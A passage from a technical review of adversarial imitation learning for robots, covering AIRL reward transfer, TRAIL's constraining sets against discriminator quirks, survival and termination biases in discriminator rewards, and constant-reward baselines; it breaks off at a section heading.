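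That makes the original result more credible, although the reason for the difference is unclear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that SAC's bonus for randomness leaves a trace of the training environment in the reward. This explanation fits awkwardly with the original derivation, which already assumes an expert with such a bonus. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) presents the same combination but attributes the difference to the extra variance that comes from learning on an older policy's data. SAC uses the bonus and also learns from old data, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. An algorithm that reuses old data without the bonus might have separated them, but when Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried one, its gradients vanished during imitation.

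### A disputed repair to the theorem

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also criticise decomposability. In their counterexample, the first and third of three states lead only to themselves, and the second leads to each of the three with probability one third. The second state links all three, so decomposability holds. But when the next state is random whatever action the robot takes, the equations constrain only the average potential of the possible next states, so different rewards can fit. This gap matters only when outcomes are random. If a separate action reliably leads to each state, the original argument still works.

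Zhang, Zhou and Zhou propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix, |S| is the number of states, and the rank is the number of independent equations. They use random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always satisfy the condition, and conclude that AIRL's design doesn't cause poor transfer.

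The hall-and-rooms example contradicts this. Its P − I has rank 2, as the condition requires for three states, yet the behaviour fits both the true reward and the false one that gives 5 for the hall. The proof is wrong because it solves for potentials that leave the reward unchanged, whereas the harmful ones change the reward without changing the behaviour. So meeting the condition, as large environments usually do, doesn't guarantee that AIRL finds the true reward. The error in the proof doesn't affect the experiments with PPO and SAC.

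### Watching the expert in more than one environment

AIRL avoids the shaping problem by assuming the reward depends only on the state. When the reward may also depend on actions, researchers can instead observe the expert pursuing the same goal under different dynamics. For example, a reward for going through a particular door that explains a robot's choices in one building will not explain them in a building with the rooms swapped.

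If two experts' policies are known perfectly and their environments meet a formal condition, only the true reward, up to a constant, fits both experts. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this guarantee fails with a finite number of demonstrations. Its example has two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The formal condition holds as long as actions have some effect in the second environment, however small. But both experts behave nearly at random, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains their behavior almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave the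 rewarding state when it should stay.

The two environments therefore have to differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference by an angle between the sets of shaping terms that each environment permits, and prove that the bound on transfer error shrinks as the angle grows. They tested this on a grid where two experts faced wind from different directions. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to new conditions. With one expert and no restriction on the reward, their guarantee covers only environments similar to the original. This fits AIRL's failure in the altered maze when g could depend on actions.

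In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert should demonstrate next. Their algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Across 100 small mazes, choosing actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that a fixed rotation reached with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

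Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments not used in training. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments, the worst shortfall was 0.13 with active choice, 0.20 with rotation and 0.24 with a single fixed environment. GAIL, which learned from a single environment, had a shortfall of 0.96, worse than behavioural cloning at 0.20. This supports the view that GAIL's reward is poorly suited to reuse, but the comparison didn't include AIRL. The environments were small enough to list every state, and their method assumes an optimal expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

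### Shaping and quirks are different problems

AIRL is designed to handle reward shaping. Its theorem doesn't apply when a quirk separates expert from learner and no policy can remove it. Fu and colleagues don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions.

Step 2 of the derivation drops the term log [p_E(s)/p_L(s)] because a matching learner reaches every state as often as the expert. If the learner can't do that, the term stays in f. In the previous section's brightness example, the term stays higher for bright states than for dark ones, however good the learner becomes at the task. Restricting g to the state doesn't exclude such differences, because scene brightness and gripper colour are both part of the state.

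The leftover term may do little harm during training, since AIRL's reward is the logit and the learner can't influence the term. It may do harm when someone reuses the reward. Suppose g has absorbed the brightness term and an engineer uses g to train a robot that can move between a sunlit room and a dim one. Each step in the light is now worth 2.94 more than a step in the dark, so the robot can increase its reward by staying in the sunlit room.

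A quirk that the learner can copy causes a different error. Suppose the expert turns a light on 95 per cent of the time out of habit, and the learner learns to do the same. Then f is log π_E, which favours turning the light on by log(0.95/0.05), again 2.94. The habit counts as a preference under the theorem's assumption that everything the expert does reflects its reward. Demonstrations in a second environment wouldn't correct this if the expert kept the habit there.

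The original experiments were unlikely to reveal either error. During training the expert and the learner had the same body in the same simulator, so the learner could in principle match the expert in every respect. The experts were also policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, so they were less likely than a human demonstrator to have habits unrelated to that reward.

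## What happens when a robot learns from camera images?

In the simulated walking and running tasks of the early GAIL and AIRL papers, the discriminator's input was a short list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. A colour image only 64 pixels square contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have no bearing on the task. Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind ran the fullest experiments on what a discriminator does with such images, and presented them in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning.

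### Two simulated arms

The robots were simulations of two commercial arms, the Kinova Jaco and the Sawyer. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D controller. The true reward was 1 for every time step when the task was complete and 0 otherwise, so an episode of 200 steps earned at most 200. Żołna and colleagues used this reward to score the imitation learners but not to train them. The discriminator received single frames without the expert's actions.

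Żołna and colleagues first tested four tasks to which they had added no quirks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, an insertion task and "stack banana". Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting and failed at the rest. A learner trained on the true reward solved only lifting, probably because that reward gives no guidance until the task is complete. Plain GAIL failed, although they elsewhere call its performance on lifting satisfactory. Their method, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), reached the expert's level on all four tasks.

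TRAIL adds early stopping of the learner's episodes to GAIL, along with a method called constraining sets, which penalises the discriminator for telling expert from learner in frames that contain no task behaviour. GAIL with early stopping alone did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion. TRAIL succeeded on tasks where training on the true reward failed, which suggests that a discriminator reward can carry a good deal of information about the task.

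### Planted quirks

Żołna and colleagues expect quirks to matter more as the learner improves. They suspect the problem is worse for robots than for image generators, because an image generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives. General restrictions on the discriminator's complexity may not help. A gripper's colour is a simpler pattern than a successful lift, so a simpler discriminator could depend on the colour even more.

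In the test with the recoloured gripper, GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, even though random changes to the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images should have made shade a less reliable clue. TRAIL solved the task and outscored the human demonstrators.

In another test, the grippers matched, but the workspace contained two extra blocks, one blue and one green. The robot could ignore them and lift the red block as before. GAIL with early stopping scored about 30 and TRAIL about 180. Behavioural cloning did about as well as it had without them, so the extra blocks had not made the demonstrations much harder to copy.

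The unconstrained discriminators had reached perfect accuracy, which Żołna and colleagues attribute to memorised starting positions. To check this, they started the learner's training episodes from block positions copied out of the demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping did much better after this change, even though the evaluation episodes used new positions. This is the study's best evidence that a quirk caused the failure, because the extra blocks were still in view but their positions no longer separated expert from learner. The copied positions may also have helped because the learner trained partly on stored demonstrations, which now included a successful lift from each of its own starting positions.

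Żołna and colleagues also collected 25 held-out demonstrations of lifting with the extra blocks. GAIL's discriminator, trained with early stopping, soon gave the training demonstrations a D close to 1 and the held-out ones a D below 0.5, so it classified new lifts by the human experts as the learner's. Under the −log(1−D) reward, a frame with D = 0.99 gets a reward of 4.6, while one with D below 0.5 gets less than 0.7. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar values throughout training. This test can detect memorised details, but it would not detect reliance on a recoloured gripper, because the same gripper would appear in both the training and held-out demonstrations.

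When Żołna and colleagues replaced most of the discriminator with a fixed network of random weights and trained only a tiny classifier on top, GAIL performed reasonably with the extra blocks. With early stopping added, it beat behavioural cloning, though TRAIL still scored clearly higher. A small classifier on random features has less capacity to memorise 100 layouts, so memorisation may depend as much on the size of the trained network as on the adversarial objective.

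### A reward for provenance alone

Żołna and colleagues also replaced the discriminator with an oracle that always gave 1 to expert frames and 0 to learner frames. This imitates a discriminator that relies only on a quirk that perfectly separates the two. On plain lifting, the learner still earned roughly half of TRAIL's reward, but with the extra blocks it scored less than 5.

The oracle contained no information about lifting, but the learner could still benefit from its reward because the learner's replay buffer, the store of past steps on which it trained, included the demonstrations. Every demonstrated step earned a reward of 1, so it could learn that states resembling the demonstrations, and actions leading to them, were valuable.

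This makes success on plain lifting weak evidence that a discriminator has learned the task, since an agent can achieve about half of that success without one. The task with extra blocks is more informative because the oracle failed there and TRAIL didn't. The reward from TRAIL's discriminator must therefore have supplied something that the demonstrations in the buffer could not.

### Constraining sets

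A constraining set is a collection of frames, some from the expert and some from the learner, that only quirks can tell apart. Żołna and colleagues normally used the first 10 frames of each episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so anything that separates the two sources is a matter of appearance or starting position. The discriminator maximises

G(expert, learner) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(expert early frames, learner early frames)

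G is the quantity that GAIL's discriminator maximises, and accuracy is the share of early frames that the discriminator classifies correctly. The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] equals 1 when accuracy is at least half and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator gets 8 early frames in 10 right, training pushes its outputs for those frames in the wrong direction, but the extra term disappears if it gets only 4 in 10 right.

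The designer has to know which parts of the data don't show the task, but doesn't have to list the quirks. The same constraint covered both the gripper's colour and the positions of the blocks because both are visible from the first frame. It would not cover a quirk that appears only after the opening frames, such as a human operator closing the gripper in a characteristic, jerky way that made no difference to the lift.

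The method also works only if what the network learns from early frames carries over to later ones. But the objective allows a discriminator to ignore block positions while the arm is at rest and use them once the arm moves.

Żołna and colleagues also tried taking the constraining frames from a robot moving at random in both the expert's and the learner's settings. On a harder lifting task, with both a recoloured gripper and extra blocks, these frames worked about as well as early frames. Both versions eventually beat behavioural cloning, while GAIL made no progress. Collecting random behaviour, however, requires access to the expert's equipment. Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames made little difference, but performance gradually declined beyond 20.

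### Stopping the learner before it succeeds

Early stopping addresses a different part of the problem. Once the learner can lift the block, many frames in its data show a lifted block, and the discriminator is trained to classify all of them as the learner's. Żołna and colleagues therefore end the learner's training episodes early, so that successful frames stay rare in its data and remain a sign of the expert.

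Their adaptive rule restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has been above its running median for that episode for 10 consecutive steps. GAIL with this rule reached human performance on three tasks with the Jaco arm. A fixed limit could also work well, but the best limit differed between tasks. Stopping according to the true reward worked best, but an imitation learner doesn't normally have access to it. The adaptive rule can come close to that result only if the discriminator's scores already rise as the robot makes progress.

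Early stopping changes the density ratio by lowering the learner's recorded frequency of success. If the learner in the earlier success-and-brightness example succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but stopping leaves success in only 5 per cent of its recorded samples, the logit gap for success would rise from 0.46 to 5.14, exceeding the brightness gap of 2.94. But the discriminator would no longer compare the expert with the learner's full behaviour, so the guarantees for matched occupancy measures would no longer apply directly.

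### Neither addition was enough without altered images

Żołna and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the training images, cropped and rotated them, and added noise. When several cameras were available, they also randomly dropped some of the views. They then measured how much this data augmentation contributed. The table gives the best reward in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. All figures are approximate.

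| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone raised the score from 5 to 30, constraining sets alone raised it to 10, and the two together raised it to 180. One plausible reason is that an unaugmented discriminator can memorise whole later frames, which a constraint on the first 10 frames does little to prevent. On plain lifting, constraining sets made no clear difference once the images were augmented, so the evidence for them comes from the harder tasks.

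Żołna and colleagues also tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with extra blocks.

### Causal confusion is a different fault

Żołna and colleagues describe the discriminator's problem as "causal confusion". The term also refers to a fault in cloned policies, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy cloned from images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it brakes only when the light is already on. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard masked drives well.

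To produce the fault deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of cloned policies in two control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the number made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out data but worse at playing. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a policy given the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

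A cloned policy goes wrong when it relies on a feature, such as the brake light, that predicts the expert's next action but doesn't cause it. The brake light can't help a discriminator separate expert from learner if it works the same way in both cars. A discriminator goes wrong when it relies on a feature, such as the gripper's colour, that shows whether data came from the expert or the learner but has no bearing on the task. That colour is the same in every demonstration, so it can't help a cloned policy predict the next action.

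The experiments fit this distinction. Żołna and colleagues found that the gripper's changed appearance did not affect behavioural cloning. De Haan and colleagues found that adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance on a simulated hopping robot. They conclude that causal confusion isn't an issue for GAIL, but they base this on a single task without images. GAIL never rose above chance on their Atari games, so we can't tell from those games whether the extra number would have harmed it.

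Practice in the environment probably explains GAIL's resistance, since a policy that waits for the brake light will soon behave unlike the expert. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes of practice on the hopping robot, while De Haan and colleagues' own remedy needed only tens. Their remedy trains one policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then runs it with different subsets to find out which inputs it should use.

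Current cloned policies still show causal confusion. The general-purpose robot models in *LA4VLA* are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) treats their reliance on camera viewpoint, background and lighting as an important open problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that cloned policies also rely on irrelevant objects in view. These findings don't show that a discriminator would rely on the same features.

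### Does the result hold outside the original experiments?

One laboratory ran the TRAIL experiments in simulation, with constraining sets chosen by hand. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), Żołna, Novikov and colleagues tested those sets in a different setting. They trained a reward model to separate demonstrations from other recorded episodes, then used it to train a policy without any new practice. All the recordings for a task came from one pool, and the demonstrations were chosen at random from the successful ones. The demonstrations were therefore unlikely to differ from the other episodes in something like the gripper's colour, although the reward model could still memorise the recordings.

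Constraining sets raised the score on the Slide task from 173 to 224, but lowered it on Stack Banana from 232 to 178. Training with the true reward scored 312 on Slide and 300 on Stack Banana. The Stack Banana score may have fallen because some starting positions make success easier. Those positions would then be more common among the demonstrations, and early frames would carry information about the task after all. The follow-up also tried a reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every other frame, which scored 58 on Slide and 208 on Stack Banana. The Stack Banana score is close to the 210 that behavioural cloning achieved on all the recordings.

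Other laboratories have confirmed that differences in appearance can ruin a discriminator reward. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) changed the lighting and colours between the expert's videos and the learner's simulated world. Three existing discriminator-based methods, including one designed for mismatched scenes, scored poorly on most of these changes. A fourth, which learns to ignore random colour changes, scored better.

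Ramazzina and colleagues replaced each image with a record of which pixels had become brighter or darker since the previous frame, which removes most of the static appearance. When everything in the scene differed, their method scored 898, close to the expert's score, against 203 for the method that learns to ignore colour changes. When only the background differed, the scores were 858 and 441.

They also tested simulated hands that opened doors and used hammers, this time adding the true reward to the discriminator's reward. When the colour changed in the hammer task, their new method scored 177, close to the expert's 184. The colour-ignoring method scored 118, and a method with no protection against mismatch scored −2. The comparison doesn't include a learner trained on the true reward alone, so it is unclear whether the unprotected discriminator misled the learner or just failed to help.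 The new method was not always best. When the door task's lighting changed, it scored 111 and the colour-ignoring method scored 150. The new method also discards colour when the task depends on it, as in sorting red blocks from blue ones.

These experiments support the finding about the gripper more directly than the finding about memorised block positions, because the researchers built in a systematic difference between expert and learner. *SeMAIL* (2023) is closer to the experiment with extra blocks, because it tested imitation from images with complex distractors. Its method models the task-relevant and irrelevant parts of the image separately, and it beat three other methods on almost all of the six visual control tasks.

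*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its discriminator compares expert and learner in the compressed representation of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Across 12 visual manipulation problems, the system consistently outperformed a strong form of behavioural cloning trained on the same demonstrations. Image-based discriminators can therefore be useful without TRAIL's constraining sets. But the system also starts from an existing policy and plans ahead, so its success doesn't show how much of its reward depends on quirks.

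Some researchers have abandoned discriminators, usually because training was unstable. *NIL* (2025) compares videos directly instead, citing discriminators' tendency to overfit quickly. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that an overly powerful discriminator produced poor policies in some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) describes a similar problem in methods that learn from videos of a different-looking scene. A discriminator that relies on quirks could cause these problems, but so could one that simply learns faster than the policy.

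### Keeping the images away from the discriminator

A policy can use a camera even if its discriminator doesn't. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) similarly gave the policy and discriminator different inputs, though without camera images. They used groups of three wheeled robots. Each robot acted on its own sensor readings, while the discriminator received the actions and 23 measures of the group's behaviour, such as its average speed and how closely the robots gathered. They withheld the individual readings from the discriminator to prevent it from using accidental differences between the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour. The policies, trained in simulation, performed comparably on real robots.

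Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, tried this with a vision-language-action model that had to put objects on a plate in simulation. The policy received images and an instruction, but in the final version its discriminator received only eight joint positions. The object reached the plate in 76.6 per cent of episodes, up from 26.2 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for the expert, another trained model. This discriminator couldn't use lighting or background, but it also had no direct information about where the object was.

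An earlier version also gave the discriminator the robot's actions. The discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998, but the policy succeeded only 25.4 per cent of the time. This looks like a discriminator relying on a quirk, and Zhu and Wang suspect that the actions made separation too easy. But removing the actions and restraining the discriminator didn't help until they also raised the policy's learning rate, the size of its training steps, to 25 times its previous value. Success then rose to 68.8 per cent. At the old rate, even a method that used the expert's own action probabilities had reached only 28.1 per cent. The early failure may therefore have had little to do with what the discriminator had learned.

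Success rates during training were no more reliable. When Zhu and Wang replaced the discriminator's output with random noise, the policy's success rate still peaked at 42 per cent during training, although they did not evaluate that policy separately.

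## Can a reward that has learned nothing still produce the right behaviour?

A policy trained on a reward that contains no information about the task can still perform well. Zhu and Wang's random-noise run, which peaked at 42 per cent success, is some evidence of this. The effect is clearest in tasks where episodes can end early, because the sign of the reward alone may produce the right behaviour.

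### Survival bias and termination bias

The learner normally collects no reward after an episode ends, so the state after the end is implicitly worth zero. An always-positive reward therefore encourages long episodes (survival bias), and an always-negative reward encourages short ones (termination bias).

Suppose a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 for every sample. A robot has to reach a goal, and reaching it ends the episode. It can get there in 20 steps or loiter until a time limit of 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total reward is:

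| Discriminator reward | Each step | Finish in 20 steps | Loiter for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.693 | 12.6 | 60.0 |
| log D | −0.693 | −12.6 | −60.0 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under log D, the robot does best by reaching the goal, although nothing in the reward refers to the goal. Under −log(1−D), it does best by loitering. If the task is to balance and the episode ends when the robot falls, log D still favours ending the episode, so the robot does best by falling over, while −log(1−D) now favours the right behaviour, which is balancing.

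Training the discriminator doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A perfect discriminator assigns a D of 0 to the step back, 0.5 to the step from 1 to 2, and 2/3 to the step to the goal. With the reward −log(1−D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour earns more unless the discount factor is below about 0.73, and Orsini and colleagues found that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well in practice.

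This seems to conflict with the theory that GAIL's reward pulls the learner towards the expert's occupancy measure. But Orsini and colleagues point out that the link between the reward formulas and distances between occupancy measures assumes all episodes have the same length.

### What constant rewards achieved

Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 and used −log(1−D) as the reward, so the learner received 0.693 per step and no information from the demonstrations. It scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's true reward includes one point for each step the robot stays upright, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the robot could have earned nearly all of that score by balancing on the spot.

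The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated Kuka arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The learner failed completely even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara compared constant rewards with trained discriminators in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal. In DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and open a door. In the other three worlds, an episode can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends at any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts as success only if the red door is already open. DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from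 60 episodes across three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), trained | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D, trained | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Logit, trained | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The perfect score for log D on Empty is no evidence that the discriminator learned anything, because a constant penalty scored the same. On RedBlueDoors, the constant penalty never succeeded and the trained discriminator succeeded 83 per cent of the time, so the discriminator must have supplied useful information. On DistShift, a constant penalty accounts for 65 of the 85 points. Conversely, the discriminator for −log(1−D) may have learned a good deal about the task, but the learner still kept every episode going until the time limit.

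Jena and colleagues say that the agent sometimes succeeds on GoToDoor under a constant reward because it heads for the nearest door, which should be red a quarter of the time. Their text gives a matching success rate of 25 per cent, but their table gives 38 per cent.

### The logit is neutral only at D = 0.5

Jena and colleagues call the logit a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative, and they recommend it based on these results. They imagine a discriminator that gives +R for every expert action and −R for every other action, so a learner gains nothing by looping or by ending the episode early with a wrong action. But the logit also has a termination bias, because a learner that can't yet imitate the expert gets mostly negative rewards. If D is 0.1 at every step, the discounted return is −40 for finishing in 20 steps and −190 for continuing for 200.

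Even with a perfect discriminator, the average reward per step stays below zero until the learner matches the expert exactly. The reward here is the discriminator's logit, and its average over the learner's own samples equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between learner and expert, a measure of difference that is zero for a perfect match and positive otherwise.

A quirk the learner can't control makes that penalty permanent. In the earlier success-and-brightness example, the average logit starts at −1.34 per step, with −0.83 of that from brightness. Once the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the average is −0.84, almost all of it from brightness. This penalty favours ending the episode sooner, whether the episode ends on success or on failure. When it ends on success, the robot is pushed to succeed sooner, so a discriminator that relies on a quirk can appear to have learned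 the task.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, and its results conflict with those from the grid worlds. The logit scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where falling ends the episode, while −log(1−D) matched the expert on all three. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, all eight scored within 0.04 of one another. The choice of formula therefore mattered mainly where the learner could affect episode length.

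However, survival bias does not fully explain the successes. Wang also tried eᴰ, which is always at least 1 and so rewards survival, but it failed on Ant. Under eᴰ, a sample with D = 0.9 receives only about twice as much reward as one with D = 0.1, compared with about 22 times as much under −log(1−D). The reward for surviving therefore probably outweighed the differences based on the discriminator's output. The reinforcement-learning algorithm also mattered. On a two-legged walking task, the logit did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which reuses old experience.

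Termination bias also affects simulated traffic. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated road users on recordings of real traffic, using the discriminator's logit as the reward. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road, so when the average reward is negative, vehicles often learn to crash as soon as possible. An earlier system added 5 to every reward. The paper instead adjusts the added amount throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. Applying this to the earlier system cut its rate of collisions between vehicles from 1.09 to 0.67 per cent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent on another. On the second dataset, though, the simulated vehicles ended up slightly further from where the real ones had gone.

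Konstantinidis and colleagues found that stronger discriminators gave vehicles less incentive to avoid crashing, because they classified the simulated driving more confidently, which lowered the average reward. Adding a constant to the reward brought its average to a chosen target. On one dataset the best target was 33 per step, so most of the reward came from the constant. The constant encodes that crashing is bad, so a low collision rate can't be credited to the discriminator alone. Higher targets made the vehicles safer but eventually less realistic.

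### Giving the end of an episode a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues repair the bias by giving the state after the end a learned reward. They add an absorbing state, which the learner enters when an episode ends and then never leaves, and mark it with an extra input feature. Both the expert's and the learner's finished episodes contain this state, so the discriminator can learn how typical it is of the expert to have finished. The total reward from the last real step T onwards becomes

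r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(absorbing) + γ² · r(absorbing) + …

With D = 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, the reward −log(1−D) is now 0.693 at every step, forever. An agent that finishes after 20 steps receives a discounted reward of 12.6 before the end and 56.7 after it, for a total of 69.3. The total is the same whenever the agent finishes, so loitering no longer increases it.

With this repair, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues compared reward formulas on five tasks where better behaviour made episodes longer. Without absorbing states, −log(1−D) performed much better than the alternatives. They attribute this advantage largely to reward bias, not imitation, and it disappeared when absorbing states were added.

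Jena and colleagues list three drawbacks. The programmer has to modify the environment, which may be impossible when it is a real machine or closed software. The learner may need more practice, because it also has to match how often the expert is in the absorbing state. And a single absorbing state can't distinguish success from failure, since reaching the goal and falling into lava both lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after the end together count for 99 times as much as the reward for a single step, so they can outweigh the difference in reward between the right door and the wrong one. Their version of the method succeeded on GoToDoor only 26 per cent of the time.

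Kostrikov and colleagues also tried computing the infinite sum directly, as γ · r(absorbing)/(1−γ), but training was much less stable.

According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, people design the conditions that end an episode, and these conditions contain information about the task. In CartPole, where the episode ends when a pole falls, a learner needs only the sign of the reward. Absorbing states let all algorithms exploit this information equally, without removing it. The library therefore recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default it does not allow GAIL or AIRL to train on episodes of varying length. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the bias with two tests, one in which every true reward is +1 and one in which every true reward is −1.

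### Searching for a better formula

In their 2025 search with a language model, Chirra and colleagues tried 200 formulas, using each to train a learner on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The winning formula, with x as the logit, was

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

The sigmoid of x is D, so the formula equals D³/(D² + (1−D)²). It gives 0.001 at D = 0.1, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.89 at D = 0.9. The reward is always between 0 and 1, and is almost zero for behaviour the discriminator confidently classifies as the learner's.

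Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's logits during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. At a logit of −2, GAIL's formula still gives 18 per cent of the reward it gives at D = 0.5, while the new formula gives less than 1 per cent. They argue that rewarding poor behaviour makes GAIL's reward noisy. On HalfCheetah, learners trained with the new formula became more decisive in their actions than those trained with GAIL's, and came close to a learner trained on the true reward.

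The new formula still has a survival bias. An uninformative discriminator would give a reward of 0.25 per step, making 200 steps worth almost five times as much as 20. The search may have favoured this bias because losing ends the game in Space Invaders. The logit and log D did poorly on the related games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the learner to lose early.

Two results suggest that the formula's shape matters as well as its sign. The formula raised average performance on robot tasks where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and it outperformed each of its two factors used alone, although both are also positive and bounded. But across three games, GAIL's formula scored higher under two of the five ways of regularising the discriminator, including no regularisation.

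### When the data makes up for the reward

An uninformative reward can also work for reasons other than episode length. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero or another constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies performed at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

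Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained good policies from random rewards and from the true reward with its sign reversed. They attribute this to offline algorithms penalising actions that lead outside the recorded data. If the recordings contain mostly sensible behaviour, or if failed episodes are cut short, staying within the data is a good policy. In their grid-world example, the recordings stopped when an agent touched lava, and the offline learner reached the goal under all three wrong rewards tested, while behaviour cloning failed.

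This matters for any discriminator reward used offline. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the reward's effect from the effects of the data and the algorithm.

### A constant reward as the baseline

Every reported success of a discriminator reward should appear beside a run in which a constant replaces the discriminator's output and everything else stays the same, including the starting policy and any demonstrations the learner trains on. The majority-class baseline serves the same purpose in classification. If 95 per cent of emails are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through is 95 per cent accurate, so a trained filter's accuracy means little without that figure for comparison.

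Experiments should try both a positive and a negative constant, because either may suit the task. A third run could use the discriminator's average reward as the constant, which would keep its typical incentive to prolong or shorten episodes and remove everything else. When episodes have a fixed length, a constant reward gives the learner no direction, but the run still measures what the starting policy and the data achieve without guidance from the reward.

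Both runs also need the same final evaluation, because a run's best result during training can be misleading. In the later part of Zhu and Wang's main run, success during training varied between 42 and 77 per cent.

If a discriminator's reward outperforms a constant penalty, the discriminator's output helped, though some of that help could still come from a quirk that happens to accompany success. In the grid worlds, log D scored 100 per cent on both Empty and DoorKey. It beat a constant penalty by 75 percentage points on DoorKey but only matched it on Empty.

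## Which tests expose a classifier that is right for the wrong reason?

Comparing a discriminator with a constant reward can't show whether the discriminator's contribution comes from task-relevant features or from a quirk. Researchers in language processing and computer vision faced the same uncertainty when classifiers scored well on benchmarks without doing the intended task. They blamed dataset artifacts, which are patterns introduced by data collection that happen to predict the label. Several of their tests can be adapted to discriminators.

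### Hiding the part that the task requires

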